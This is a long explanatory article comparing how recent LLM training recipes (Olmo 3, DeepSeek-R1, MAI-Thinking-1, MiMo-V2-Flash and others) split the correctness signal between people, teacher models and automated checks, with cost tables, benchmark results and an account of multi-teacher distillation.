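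Developers can also choose between sources item by item. To build its cold-start data, the Qwen team had QwQ-32B write several answers to each problem. People assessed the answers only where QwQ-32B consistently failed to find a correct one. Repeated failure may mean that the problem is hard or that the reference answer is wrong, and a person can tell which.

Lambert's advice to send difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model follows the same logic. Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of responses, of which 2,000 are hard to judge. A model charges 1 cent per pair and is right on 95% of the easy pairs and 55% of the hard ones. People charge $5 and are right on 90% of the easy pairs, where they sometimes lose concentration, and 80% of the hard ones:

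| Who judges | Cost | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | $100 | 87% |
| People only | $50,000 | 88% |
| People on the hard pairs, model on the rest | $10,080 | 92% |

The mixture beats either option alone, but only if the developer can identify the hard pairs. Giving people 2,000 random pairs would cost the same, but accuracy would be just over 87%. The developer could select the pairs on which a model has low confidence, but this would miss pairs where the model is confidently wrong.

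### One budget, two teams

Suppose two teams each have $100,000 to improve an 8-billion-parameter model. One works on competition mathematics, where many models are stronger than its own. The other works on a specialised kind of program that tests can check but that no existing model writes better than the team's own. Both teams also want 5,000 human comparisons to make their model pleasant to use.

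The prices below combine the published figures with two assumptions, that a comparison costs $5 and that correcting an example costs $10. The training costs are Qwen's GPU hours at DeepSeek's $2 an hour:

| | Stronger teacher available | At the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for SFT | 800,000 from the teacher: $10,000 | 3,000 passing rollouts, corrected by people: $30,000 |
| Main training | On-policy distillation: $3,600 | RLVR: $35,840 |
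| Human comparisons | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Left over | $61,400 | $9,160 |

The frontier team would gain very little from copying the other team's plan, though it would save a lot of money. A teacher of equal ability would grade nearly every token as fine, and a weaker one would make the model worse. The hundreds of bits in each response would describe how to write programs no better than the ones the model already writes. One bit from a test suite is more useful to this team because it can identify a program that is better than anything the available models usually produce.

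The frontier team also has a problem because it has little left over, and all its progress depends on the tests. If the tests are weak, the team should probably pay for fewer comparisons or a shorter RLVR run and spend the savings on better tests. The corrected examples are harder to cut if the model rarely passes the tests, but a model that already passes 15% of the time may need hardly any, like R1-Zero.

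The mathematics team should spend on distillation until its student stops catching up with the teacher, then try a better-matched teacher if there is one. After that, its $61,400 would pay for 30,700 GPU hours of RLVR, more than Qwen used in its comparison. The student would start RLVR with a much higher pass rate than before distillation, so it would produce correct answers to reinforce on more of the hard problems.

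## How have published recipes divided the work?

When OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions in 2022, people supplied nearly all the correctness signal. By December 2025, the Allen Institute for AI had trained Olmo 3 Think without asking anyone to compare responses. Other models supplied its examples and comparisons, and executable checks supplied much of the reward in reinforcement learning.

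### From labellers to teachers and checks

InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 recipe, had three steps, and each relied on people to decide what was right. Lambert reports about 10,000 mostly human-written examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning against that reward model.

Tülu 3 (2024) used about a hundred times as many SFT examples, and other models wrote most of them. The developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and used its largest version as one of the teachers. They then trained on about a million preference pairs, followed by RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. The prompts scored by checks made up only 0.5% of all the examples, pairs and prompts combined.

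The main training stage for DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, after a short cold start and before a broader round of SFT. DeepSeek was already using its own reasoning models as teachers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company transferred patterns of verification and reflection from an R1-series model to DeepSeek-V3 while controlling the style and length of V3's responses.

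Later recipes put more work into reinforcement learning. *Rank4Gen* (2026), a paper on selecting documents for language models, credits the performance of DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) to large-scale post-training. It also mentions a system that generates tasks for agents. According to Lambert, GLM-5 (February 2026) has three stages of reinforcement learning before a final round of distillation.

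This table shows which source decides what is right in five of the recipes:

| Recipe | Before post-training | SFT | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | People's text | People | People | Reward model fitted to people's comparisons |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Mostly people's text | Mostly teachers | Model judge | Checks |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Mostly people's text | Its own earlier models, after filtering | No separate stage | Checks, later joined by reward models |
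| Olmo 3 Think (December 2025) | People's text, then about half models' text | Teachers | A stronger and a weaker model | Checks, with a model judge for chat |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | People's text | Its own specialists | No separate stage | Task feedback, human preferences and safety signals |

The last two recipes differ most in their use of teachers. Olmo 3 uses text from many other companies' models. The first design principle in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is that a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them. Microsoft AI accepts that imitation is faster, but argues that it makes a model less steerable and less robust during long reinforcement learning. MAI-Thinking-1 therefore began reinforcement learning without examples of written-out reasoning, and SFT later trained it on reasoning from its own specialists.

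MAI-Thinking-1 still needed people to say how an assistant should behave, because no test suite can set some of the weights in its reward. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* explains that the reward treats both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals as defects, and weights them by how much harm could result.

### People's text, chosen with models' help

Most pretraining text comes from people, but developers decide which documents a model trains on and how often. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition, removed about 85% of them, and removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion.

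A small classifier then scored each page for quality. Its examples of good text came from four collections. OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat consist mainly of text by OpenAI's models, WildChat records people's conversations with ChatGPT, and ELI5 contains answers from a Reddit forum. Its examples of poor text were web pages. The classifier therefore gives higher scores to pages that resemble good answers to questions, and models wrote many of the answers in its training data.

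The scores determine how much each page influences training. In one example from Ettinger's team, training skips the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and repeats the top 5% seven times, although nobody checks whether those top pages are true.

Benchmark answer keys also influenced the choice of pretraining text for Olmo 3. The researchers trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures of topics and sources. They measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions, then used the results to choose the mixture for the full model. This greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software.

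Microsoft AI pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, papers and other human writing. It added no text generated by language models and tried to remove any that its sources contained. The next 3.55 trillion tokens, for mid-training, came from the same collection.

Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, doubts that this removed every example of model-written reasoning, because the web is now full of them. He also suspects that other Western laboratories pretrain on text from their own earlier models, though he says he has no inside information.

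### Mid-training on model-written text

Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, which was less than 2% of the amount in pretraining. Adding up the published list of datasets by type gives these shares:

| Material | Share of tokens | Main author |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific papers | 32% | People |
| Code from public repositories | 10% | People |
| Mathematics | 19% | Models, often rewriting web pages |
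| Python programs | 10% | Models, rewriting people's code |
| Questions and answers | 14% | Models, working from Reddit, Wikipedia and other web text |
| Written-out reasoning | 8% | Models |
| Instructions and responses | 6% | Models, or templates applied to older datasets |

Ettinger's team labels about 57% of this material as synthetic. Around 5 percentage points of that come from Flan, a collection that uses templates rather than models to turn existing datasets into instructions, so models wrote or rewrote roughly half of the tokens.

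For much of this text, people supplied the content and a model changed the presentation. Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages, and GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. Checks played a smaller part. Programs verified that the final answers were correct for 159 million tokens of reasoning, and a tool for spotting faulty code helped filter the Python programs.

The researchers tested new material with a method they called a microanneal. In the standard version, they trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens of the new material and 5 billion of web text, then compared the result with the same model trained instead on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. With the Reddit questions, the model scored 58.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 55.6 without them, but its score on school mathematics was 21.2, compared with 22.4.

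Model-written text wasn't always an improvement. Of five synthetic subsets of Nvidia's Nemotron collection, only the one with varied questions and answers was worth using. The other four did worse than natural text.

In longer tests, removing the reasoning and instruction data from an intermediate version of the 100-billion-token mixture lowered the average mathematics score from 48.7 to 43.1. Code and general-knowledge scores also fell. Another mixture in these tests replaced questions and instructions with more mathematics, code and reasoning. It scored 3.5 points higher than the final mixture in mathematics, but nearly 8 points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science.

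### Olmo 3 from start to finish

The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think went through seven rounds of training, counting the extension of reinforcement learning that produced version 3.1:

| Round | Training | What decides what is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens; 512 GPUs for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 | People's text, weighted by filters |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, run twice; 1,024 GPUs for about 1.5 days | People and models, about half each |
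| Longer texts | 100 billion tokens; 1,024 GPUs for about a day | Two-thirds mid-training data, one-third long papers |
| SFT | Four trial runs; 256 GPUs each for 36 hours | Teachers' reasoning and answers |
| DPO | Several trial runs; 64 GPUs each, about 18 hours in all | A stronger model's response over a weaker one's |
| Reinforcement learning | About 5 days | Checks, with a model judge for chat |
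| More reinforcement learning | 224 GPUs for 21 days | The same |

Both mid-training runs used the same data, and the developers averaged the resulting models. In the third round, they inserted extra tasks into nearly half of the long papers. Olmo 3's predecessor wrote these tasks, some of which involved counting how often a word appeared in a passage.

For the preference pairs in the DPO round, the developers had a stronger and a weaker model answer the same prompt and assumed that the stronger model's response was better, so they needed no human labels or judge. Suppose the stronger model writes a correct median function 90% of the time and the weaker one 40% of the time, independently. Only the stronger model's function is correct in 54% of pairs, and only the weaker one's in 4%, so when exactly one function is correct, the label is right 93% of the time. In the remaining 42% of all pairs,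 both functions are correct or both are wrong, so the model can only learn a difference in style or in the kind of mistake.

The scores of the base model changed as follows. Each is an average over several benchmarks:

| After | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice | Other multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| Mid-training | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 85.7 |
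| Longer texts | 61.4 | 39.7 | 74.3 | 85.6 |

Mid-training improved every average, with the largest gain by far in mathematics. The third round enabled the model to handle longer texts but undid 8 of the 21 points gained in mathematics.

Post-training used harder benchmarks. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems:

| After | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
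|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 73.5 | 75.8 | 37.0 | 69.1 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 81.9 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.8 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| More reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 83.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

DPO gave the largest gains in programming and chat, while reinforcement learning nearly doubled the IFBench score. Following precise instructions suits RLVR because a program can check many of them. Chat is harder to check, and the whole improvement on AlpacaEval had disappeared by the end of the longer run. Some smaller changes may be due to chance. Repeated evaluations on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of about half a point, so the 0.8-point gain from the first round of reinforcement learning is weak evidence of progress.

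### Tokens, compute and scores

How much of Olmo 3's training came from each source? The answer depends on what one counts.

People supplied nearly all of the training tokens. Pretraining accounts for about 95% of the tokens in the three base-model rounds, and its text came from people. Post-training uses too few tokens to change the overall share much.

Pretraining used most of the computing power, at about 977,000 GPU hours (processors multiplied by time). Mid-training and the SFT trials took about 37,000 each. The longer run of reinforcement learning took 113,000, which is roughly a tenth of the total and three times as many as either mid-training or the SFT trials. RLVR needs a full rollout for each verdict, so a source that contributes very little text can use a lot of computing power.

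These figures leave out the computing power used to train the teachers. Olmo 3 used reasoning from GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ-32B and other models, whose developers had already paid to train them. The estimated $2.75 million cost of the first version of Olmo 3 Think therefore understates what its training signals cost to produce.

Benchmark scores are a third way to divide the credit, and the result depends on the benchmark. On AIME 2024, the model had reached 91% of its final score by the end of SFT, so teachers seem to deserve most of the credit. On IFBench it had reached only 54%, so checks seem about as important. The choice of measure also matters within a single benchmark. After SFT, the AIME score rose by only 7.1 points, from 73.5 to 80.6, but the model failed 27% less often.

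The division would look different again if it were measured by spending. Millidge points out that companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. This work could take up a large part of a laboratory's budget but supply a tiny fraction of its training tokens.

### What do open models owe to closed ones?

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, and critics say these companies owe much of their progress to closed American models. A developer can pay for access to a closed model and train on its responses, even if the owner's terms forbid this.

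In 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that distillation now takes place during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important to performance. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek and other companies use its models in a way that resembles reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (2026) reports both claims but disagrees with Thompson's conclusion.

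If Thompson is right, open models depend on closed ones for much more than a head start. The owner of a closed model usually hides its token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it to grade each token in on-policy distillation. But they can ask it to judge rollouts or write rubrics. The closed model's judgement would then help determine what the student learns throughout reinforcement learning, and the student would inherit the judge's blind spots.

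The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes distillation as a cheap and efficient way for models to gain more powerful capabilities, and says it can speed up the spread of those capabilities, even from closed models. It adds that distillation can't directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher.

Lambert replies that distillation matters mainly in mid-training and SFT, where it introduces ways of reasoning. He thinks this also explains why some Chinese models say they are Claude, since a model trained on next-token prediction picks up phrases that appear often in its teacher's text. After distillation, a developer still has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning to get close to models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. As that later work has grown, distillation has contributed a smaller share of the final performance.

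He offers several more specific arguments:

- The companies Anthropic named used very few samples, probably to start an internal model or run a small experiment.
- Model judges are unreliable in reinforcement learning, and the strongest models cost too much to use this way.
- Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have taught GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.
- The strongest model is often not the best teacher. The developers of OpenThoughts and Olmo both struggled to switch to stronger teachers.

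The argument about cost is plausible for some projects but not all. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million rollouts. If a closed model had judged each one, reading 5,000 tokens at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the bill would have been about $266,000, more than the $202,000 DeepSeek spent on the training run. That would be a lot for a small team, but affordable for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a model. The company could also use the judge only for tasks without an executable check, or have it read only the final answers. Judging long agent tasks would cost much more.

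The argument about teachers is stronger. QwQ-32B, the best teacher in the experiments by Guha's team, is an open-weight model. If such models make good teachers, a company that loses access to Claude or GPT can switch to one. Outsiders could also find it hard to tell which teacher a company had used.

Millidge argued similarly in June 2026 that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that the big improvements come from RLVR on its own rollouts. A laboratory without a teacher could use rejection sampling instead, although this would take more computing power. He thinks the harder problems, which a closed teacher's reasoning doesn't solve, are building varied environments that models can't exploit, reducing errors in the checks, and handling the bias that arises when a model trains on rollouts from a slightly older version of itself.

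He also questions whether Western laboratories are doing anything different from Chinese ones. They pay human experts for worked solutions, while Chinese laboratories get similar material from models because it is cheaper and quicker. China has plenty of experts who could write the solutions instead, so on this view, cutting off access to closed models would raise costs without stopping progress.

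All sides have an interest in the outcome. Lambert helped to create Olmo 3, which was trained on outputs from other companies' models, and Millidge says that Zyphra also trains on such outputs. Anthropic sells access to the models it wants to protect.

Olmo 3's recipe is fully open but still depends on closed models. At least 8 billion of its 100 billion mid-training tokens came from OpenAI and Google models, including the Reddit questions and much of the reasoning. That count doesn't show how much worse the model would have been with open-weight teachers alone. The two rounds of reinforcement learning raised a score of 76.0 on AIME 2024 by less than 5 points, which seems to support Thompson's side, but they added almost 34 points on IFBench, which supports Lambert's. Neither result is strong evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, whose developers may have used far more reinforcement learning.

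MAI-Thinking-1 provides better evidence that a model can do without a closed teacher. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, well above Olmo 3.1 Think's 78.1%. But MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, 30 times as many as Olmo 3, and Microsoft AI pretrained it on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. A smaller company might not be able to afford this approach.

Much of the disagreement is about whether open-weight developers could keep improving their models without closed teachers, and how much losing those teachers would slow them down. Lambert and Millidge have good evidence that progress could continue, but less evidence that the delay would be short. Qwen's comparison of on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning suggests that a good teacher can save a great deal of time. Lambert himself expects teachers to be very useful when a company enters a new field. His example is CritPt,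 a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead.

### Why credit is hard to assign

In a table of scores after each stage, the gain shown for each source depends partly on the order of the stages. Suppose a base model scores 20 on some benchmark. SFT alone would raise its score to 50, and SFT followed by RLVR would raise it to 70. RLVR alone would raise it only to 22, because the base model rarely passes the checks. The table would show a gain of 30 points for SFT and 20 for RLVR. But leaving out SFT would lower the final score by 48 points, and leaving out RLVR would lower it by 20. These drops add up to 68 points, although the total gain was only 50.

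Ettinger's team found an interaction of this kind in Olmo 3, where reinforcement learning produced larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. Some of the improvement in the last rows of the table therefore depends on the preference pairs, even though it occurred during training on checks.

Earlier training data can also make a reward look more effective than it is. If mid-training included the test questions, a model may improve just as much with meaningless rewards as with correct ones, because training only has to bring out answers the model has already seen. Ettinger and colleagues cite this problem as a reason for releasing all their data. When they searched their own mid-training sources, they found complete copies of some benchmark test sets. Removing the copies lowered some scores substantially but not others, and the GSM8K score rose.

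Li and colleagues warn against crediting the training algorithm for an improvement just because developers describe it in the most detail. Two teams can use the same algorithm with different prompts, teachers and checks. DAPO, for example, changed both how it filtered problems and how it calculated the loss. To make recipes comparable, Li and colleagues want developers to disclose where their prompts came from, who or what wrote the reasoning, how they calculated rewards, and how much they spent.

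Even detailed reports often include guesses about what caused a result. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model does worse on tests of knowledge than Qwen 3 models of similar size, and Ettinger's team think this is mainly because the Qwen models were trained with a much larger model as teacher. That is plausible, but the two families also differ in their pretraining data, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

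Outsiders know even less about how the strongest closed models were trained. Lambert says that the developers of the most complex models haven't released full details of their training since about the time of Tülu 3. He describes ChatGPT and Claude as products of many rounds of training, possibly including specialist models that the developers merge into one. The companies don't publish the proportions of human labels, model-written text and checked tasks, so it is speculation to claim that one source explains their lead.

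Even the developers may not know how much each source contributed. Repeating Olmo 3's pretraining without one source would take about another 45 days on the same cluster, and testing every combination would be infeasible. Developers therefore test their data on small models or in short runs. Microsoft AI warns that the benefit of a new dataset often shrinks as the computing budget grows, so a source that helps in a small test may contribute much less to the finished model.

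## Why do many 2026 recipes distil their own specialists at the end?

Mathematics, programming, instruction following and conversation each have their own best training signal. When developers train one model on all these signals at once, some skills tend to improve at the expense of others. Many developers now train a separate specialist for each domain, then use the specialists as teachers for a single student. The student performs nearly as well as its specialists on the kinds of task they trained on, but often falls short on harder tasks or tasks that combine several skills.

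### Skills that compete

All of a model's skills depend on the same parameters, so an update that helps one skill can harm another. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this as a "see-saw" effect. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, discuss four common ways of combining skills, each with a weakness:

- Mixed reinforcement learning puts prompts from every domain into one run. Each prompt keeps its own kind of reward, but the domains can still interfere with one another.
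- Sequential reinforcement learning trains on one domain after another, so a later domain can undo the gains from an earlier one.
- SFT on the specialists' outputs brings back exposure bias, because the student never practises on its own mistakes.
- Parameter merging combines the specialists' internal numbers directly, either by averaging them or by adding up the changes that each specialist's training made (task arithmetic). It needs no further training, but the result depends heavily on the formula.

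Separate specialists also make a large project easier to manage. If the reward for one domain turns out to be faulty, the developers have to restart only that specialist, rather than everything as in a mixed run. Each team can also choose its own algorithm and settings, and the teams can work in parallel.

Training a model on one skill sometimes improves its other skills instead of weakening them. Xiaomi reports that reinforcement learning on software tasks also made its model better at mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks. A developer who sees this kind of transfer has less to gain from training separate specialists.

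### Training the specialists

In the recipe that Ma and colleagues describe, developers first give a base model a broad round of SFT. Every specialist starts from the resulting model, and so does the final student. Each specialist then goes through reinforcement learning with whatever signal suits its domain. For MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, Xiaomi used very different signals:

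| Domain | What decides the reward |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding and logic | Programs and a model judge, using known solutions |
| Helpfulness and safety | A model judge with rubrics and reference answers |
| Software repair | Unit tests |
| Work in a command-line terminal | Test cases, for about 30,000 tasks |
| Web development | A model judge that watches videos of the finished pages running |
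| Web search | Known answers to 150,000 questions built from chains of facts |

Preparing the software tasks took a lot of work. Xiaomi built a system to set up a working copy of each software project automatically. It succeeded 70% of the time across eight programming languages, and more than 10,000 copies could run at once.

Specialists also contributed to the start of post-training. Xiaomi trained its own specialised models to write the responses in its SFT set, which had millions of examples.

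### One student, several teachers

The last stage is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. It works like ordinary on-policy distillation, except that each batch mixes prompts from all the domains and the training program sends each of the student's rollouts to the specialist for that prompt's domain. This routing can be automatic because developers know which domain each training prompt belongs to. Users of the finished model don't have to specify a domain, because one set of parameters covers them all.

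The specialists add little to the running time. Ma and colleagues ran each one as a separate service that graded finished rollouts while the student was still generating others. Generating the student's rollouts took almost all the time.

The specialists pass on what they learned from checks and judges token by token, including any mistakes. If all of a coding specialist's tests used lists of odd length, it may have learned to write `return` straight after sorting, and it will score the student highly for doing the same. A specialist trained with a judge that favoured long answers will likewise favour tokens that lead to long answers. These mistakes may be harder to trace in the student than in the specialist, because the student's training data doesn't contain the faulty tests or the judge's verdicts.

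### A controlled comparison

Ma and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives on the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. All the methods started from the same SFT model and targeted the same three skills.

The specialists improved by very different amounts. The mathematics specialist gained 9 points on its benchmarks, while the instruction-following specialist gained 24. To stop the larger gain from dominating the results, the researchers calculated a normalised score for each domain:

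(score − SFT model's score) / (specialist's score − SFT model's score)

A model that is no better than the SFT model scores 0, and one that matches the specialist scores 1. The overall score is the average of the three domains. The table gives the overall scores from the paper, with domain scores calculated from its benchmark results:

| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
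| Distillation from specialists | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| SFT on specialists' outputs | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Merging by averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

Distillation had the best overall score and no weak domain. SFT on the specialists' outputs worked very well for following instructions but poorly for software, where a task can take up to 50 rounds of actions and an early mistake affects everything after it. Sequential training did worst in mathematics, the second of its three domains. Its mathematics score fell during training on software.

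Distillation had a small lead over mixed reinforcement learning. The two methods were 0.2 points apart on the mathematics benchmarks. More than half of the difference in the overall score came from SWE-bench Verified, where distillation scored 50.4% and mixed training 48.8%, a difference of 8 tasks out of 500. Each model attempted each task once.

The distillation step also seems to need far fewer rollouts than mixed training. It approached the specialists' level after about 25,000 rollouts for instruction following and 30,000 for software, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But training the specialists had already taken about 500,000 rollouts in total, roughly as many as the whole mixed run, so the complete recipe saves rollouts only if the developer reuses the specialists.

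### Results for MiMo-V2-Flash

Xiaomi used the same approach for MiMo-V2-Flash and published scores for 12 benchmarks. In five of them, no specialist did better than the student's own starting model, so that model served as the best available teacher:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
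| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (using tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom tasks | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 84.7 | itself | 84.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.9 | itself | 84.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.2 | itself | 22.1 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | itself | 54.1 |
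| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | itself | 86.2 |

The student scored within 2 points of each of the first six teachers, which were trained with reinforcement learning, and usually scored slightly higher. It recovered only about a third of the advantage of the BrowseComp teacher, which was trained with SFT.

The student can't learn anything new from a teacher that is a copy of the starting model, but such a teacher can keep the student from changing. Its advantages are all zero at first. If training in other domains changes how the student writes, the advantages pull it back towards the starting model. Creative writing still dropped by nearly 4 points.

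Ma and colleagues report results for the same model, but their table omits BrowseComp and creative writing, which had the two largest losses. It adds IFBench, where the student scored 66.7 and its teacher 68.9. They conclude that the student matches or exceeds its teachers on most benchmarks. This is also true of the longer table, which gives a better idea of how much a skill can decline.

### Which specialists teach best?

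A specialist that starts from the same model as the student can be a better teacher than a stronger model. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is much larger and better at mathematics. The average of the student's two AIME scores fell from 50.0 to 48.6, whereas with the original specialist it had risen to 58.4. Performance on software and instruction following hardly changed, so the damage was limited to mathematics.

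The larger model wrote differently from the student. At the start of training, the reverse KL divergence between them was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 between the student and the original specialist. Much of the feedback therefore steered the student away from certain tokens, and its output became less varied. When the researchers compared the two models on the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position, training collapsed after about 18 steps, and the student solved less than 1% of the AIME problems.

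The Qwen team, by contrast, successfully distilled the same large model into smaller ones. It first trained the small models on text from larger teachers, which probably brought them close enough to learn from the teacher's grades. Ma's student had trained on text from other sources. Sharing a starting model makes a teacher and student likely to be compatible, but it isn't the only way to make them compatible.

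The way a specialist trained also matters, even if it started from the same model. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIN4MERGE*, trained pairs of specialists from a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, one with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning. They chose versions with similar scores and distilled each into a fresh copy of the starting model:

| Domain | Starting model | SFT specialist | Its student | RL specialist | Its student |
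|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a phone | 17.7 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| Geometry | 79.7 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 84.2 | 91.5 |
| Finding items on a screen | 65.2 | 68.2 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 71.2 |

Students of specialists trained with reinforcement learning did better in every domain than students of SFT specialists, although two of the reinforcement learning specialists were weaker than their SFT counterparts. When three specialists taught one student, reinforcement learning again produced the better average, at 60.0 compared with 59.0. In geometry, however, the student of the SFT specialists scored higher, at 89.7 compared with 86.5, possibly because the SFT specialist was so much stronger in that domain.

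Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes better teachers because it changes the model less. The parameters of their reinforcement-learning specialists had moved only 20% to 37% as far from the starting model as those of their SFT specialists. They also tested a phone specialist trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. It scored the same as the specialist trained with reinforcement learning alone, but its parameters had moved more than three times as far, and its student scored only 21.4.

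Distance is a plausible explanation, but these experiments didn't vary it independently of the training method. The students also differed by less than a point on geometry and on-screen tasks, and the researchers picked each student's best version using the same benchmarks they report. The phone results are stronger evidence, with 85 successes in 351 attempts for one student and 70 for the other. They could also help explain why MiMo-V2-Flash learned so little from its SFT-trained search specialist.

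### More teachers, more tokens, more rounds

Until its latest generation of models, DeepSeek combined skills in a mixed reinforcement-learning stage. *DeepSeek-V4* reports replacing that stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists. Each specialist went through SFT and then reinforcement learning in its own domain. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, with different length penalties, so that one student could offer a quick mode and two slower ones. Beam uses only two specialists, one for agentic work and one for alignment.

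Recipes also differ in how much of the teacher's prediction they use. The simplest version compares teacher and student only on the token that the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this makes updates noisy and often unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary the size of Qwen3's, the system then has to handle nearly 2,400 times as many probabilities at each position as it would if it compared only 64 tokens.

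Using only the teacher's most probable tokens is a compromise that needs a correction. Suppose the teacher gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. If the student does the same, they contribute 0 to the reverse KL divergence. If the student gives them only 0.3 and 0.15, they contribute 0.45 × log 0.5, or −0.31. Training would therefore reward the student for moving probability to tokens that the calculation ignores. Ma and colleagues prevent this by adding the teacher's probability for each of these top tokens and subtracting the student's. In the example, this adds 0.45 and brings the total to +0.14, so matching the teacher is again best.

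In their experiments, the extra tokens didn't help. The version with 64 tokens scored 0.909 overall, compared with 0.937 for the simplest version. Specialists from the same starting model may agree with the student closely enough for the simplest version to be stable. DeepSeek used far larger models and more teachers, and its description of this stage doesn't include scores for the two versions, so it is hard to tell when the full comparison is worth the extra computation.

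Developers can also repeat the whole process. Ma and colleagues used their distilled student as the starting point for new specialists in mathematics and instruction following, then distilled those specialists back into the student. The new specialists had a normalised score of 1.030, and the student rose from 0.937 to 0.986. Some of that improvement probably comes from the second round's additional reinforcement learning on checks. Nemotron 3 Ultra's recipe also has two rounds.

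### Why some skills transfer badly

Distillation from specialists doesn't always beat mixed training. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, tested it on a 3-billion-parameter model with specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following. They averaged the scores over the three domains:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 25.7 |
| Plain distillation from three specialists | 28.1 |
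| Mixed reinforcement learning | 29.0 |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 30.5 |
| Improved distillation from three specialists | 31.2 |
| A separate distilled student for each domain | 31.6 |
| The three specialists themselves | 32.4 |

The separate students nearly matched their specialists, so the specialists were good enough teachers. Scores fell when one student had to learn from all three. That student scored 6.2 points below the separate instruction-following student in that domain, the largest gap, but only 1.9 points below the separate mathematics student in mathematics.

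Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens that contributed to the updates, which implies that responses in the other domains were about 25 times as long on average. The training objective weighted every token equally, so a long mathematical solution had far more influence than a short answer to an instruction. Ma and colleagues averaged over the tokens in each response first, which gives short and long responses equal weight. This could be one reason plain distillation worked better for them, though their model was also ten times as large.

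Gao and colleagues made three changes in *Open-MOPD*. They increased the weight of tokens from domains with short responses. They also adjusted the weights during training to favour domains where the student was still far from the specialist, because some skills transfer faster than others. Finally, they recalculated the student's probabilities before every update. Several updates in a row used the same rollouts, so without this step the later ones would have relied on grades based on an outdated version of the student.

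Together, these changes let the student recover 83.4% of the specialists' improvement, up from 35.6%. However, merging by task arithmetic recovered 71.7% without further training. A small team might reasonably try merging first, especially since the improved distillation has so far worked on only one student model.

### Tasks outside the training set

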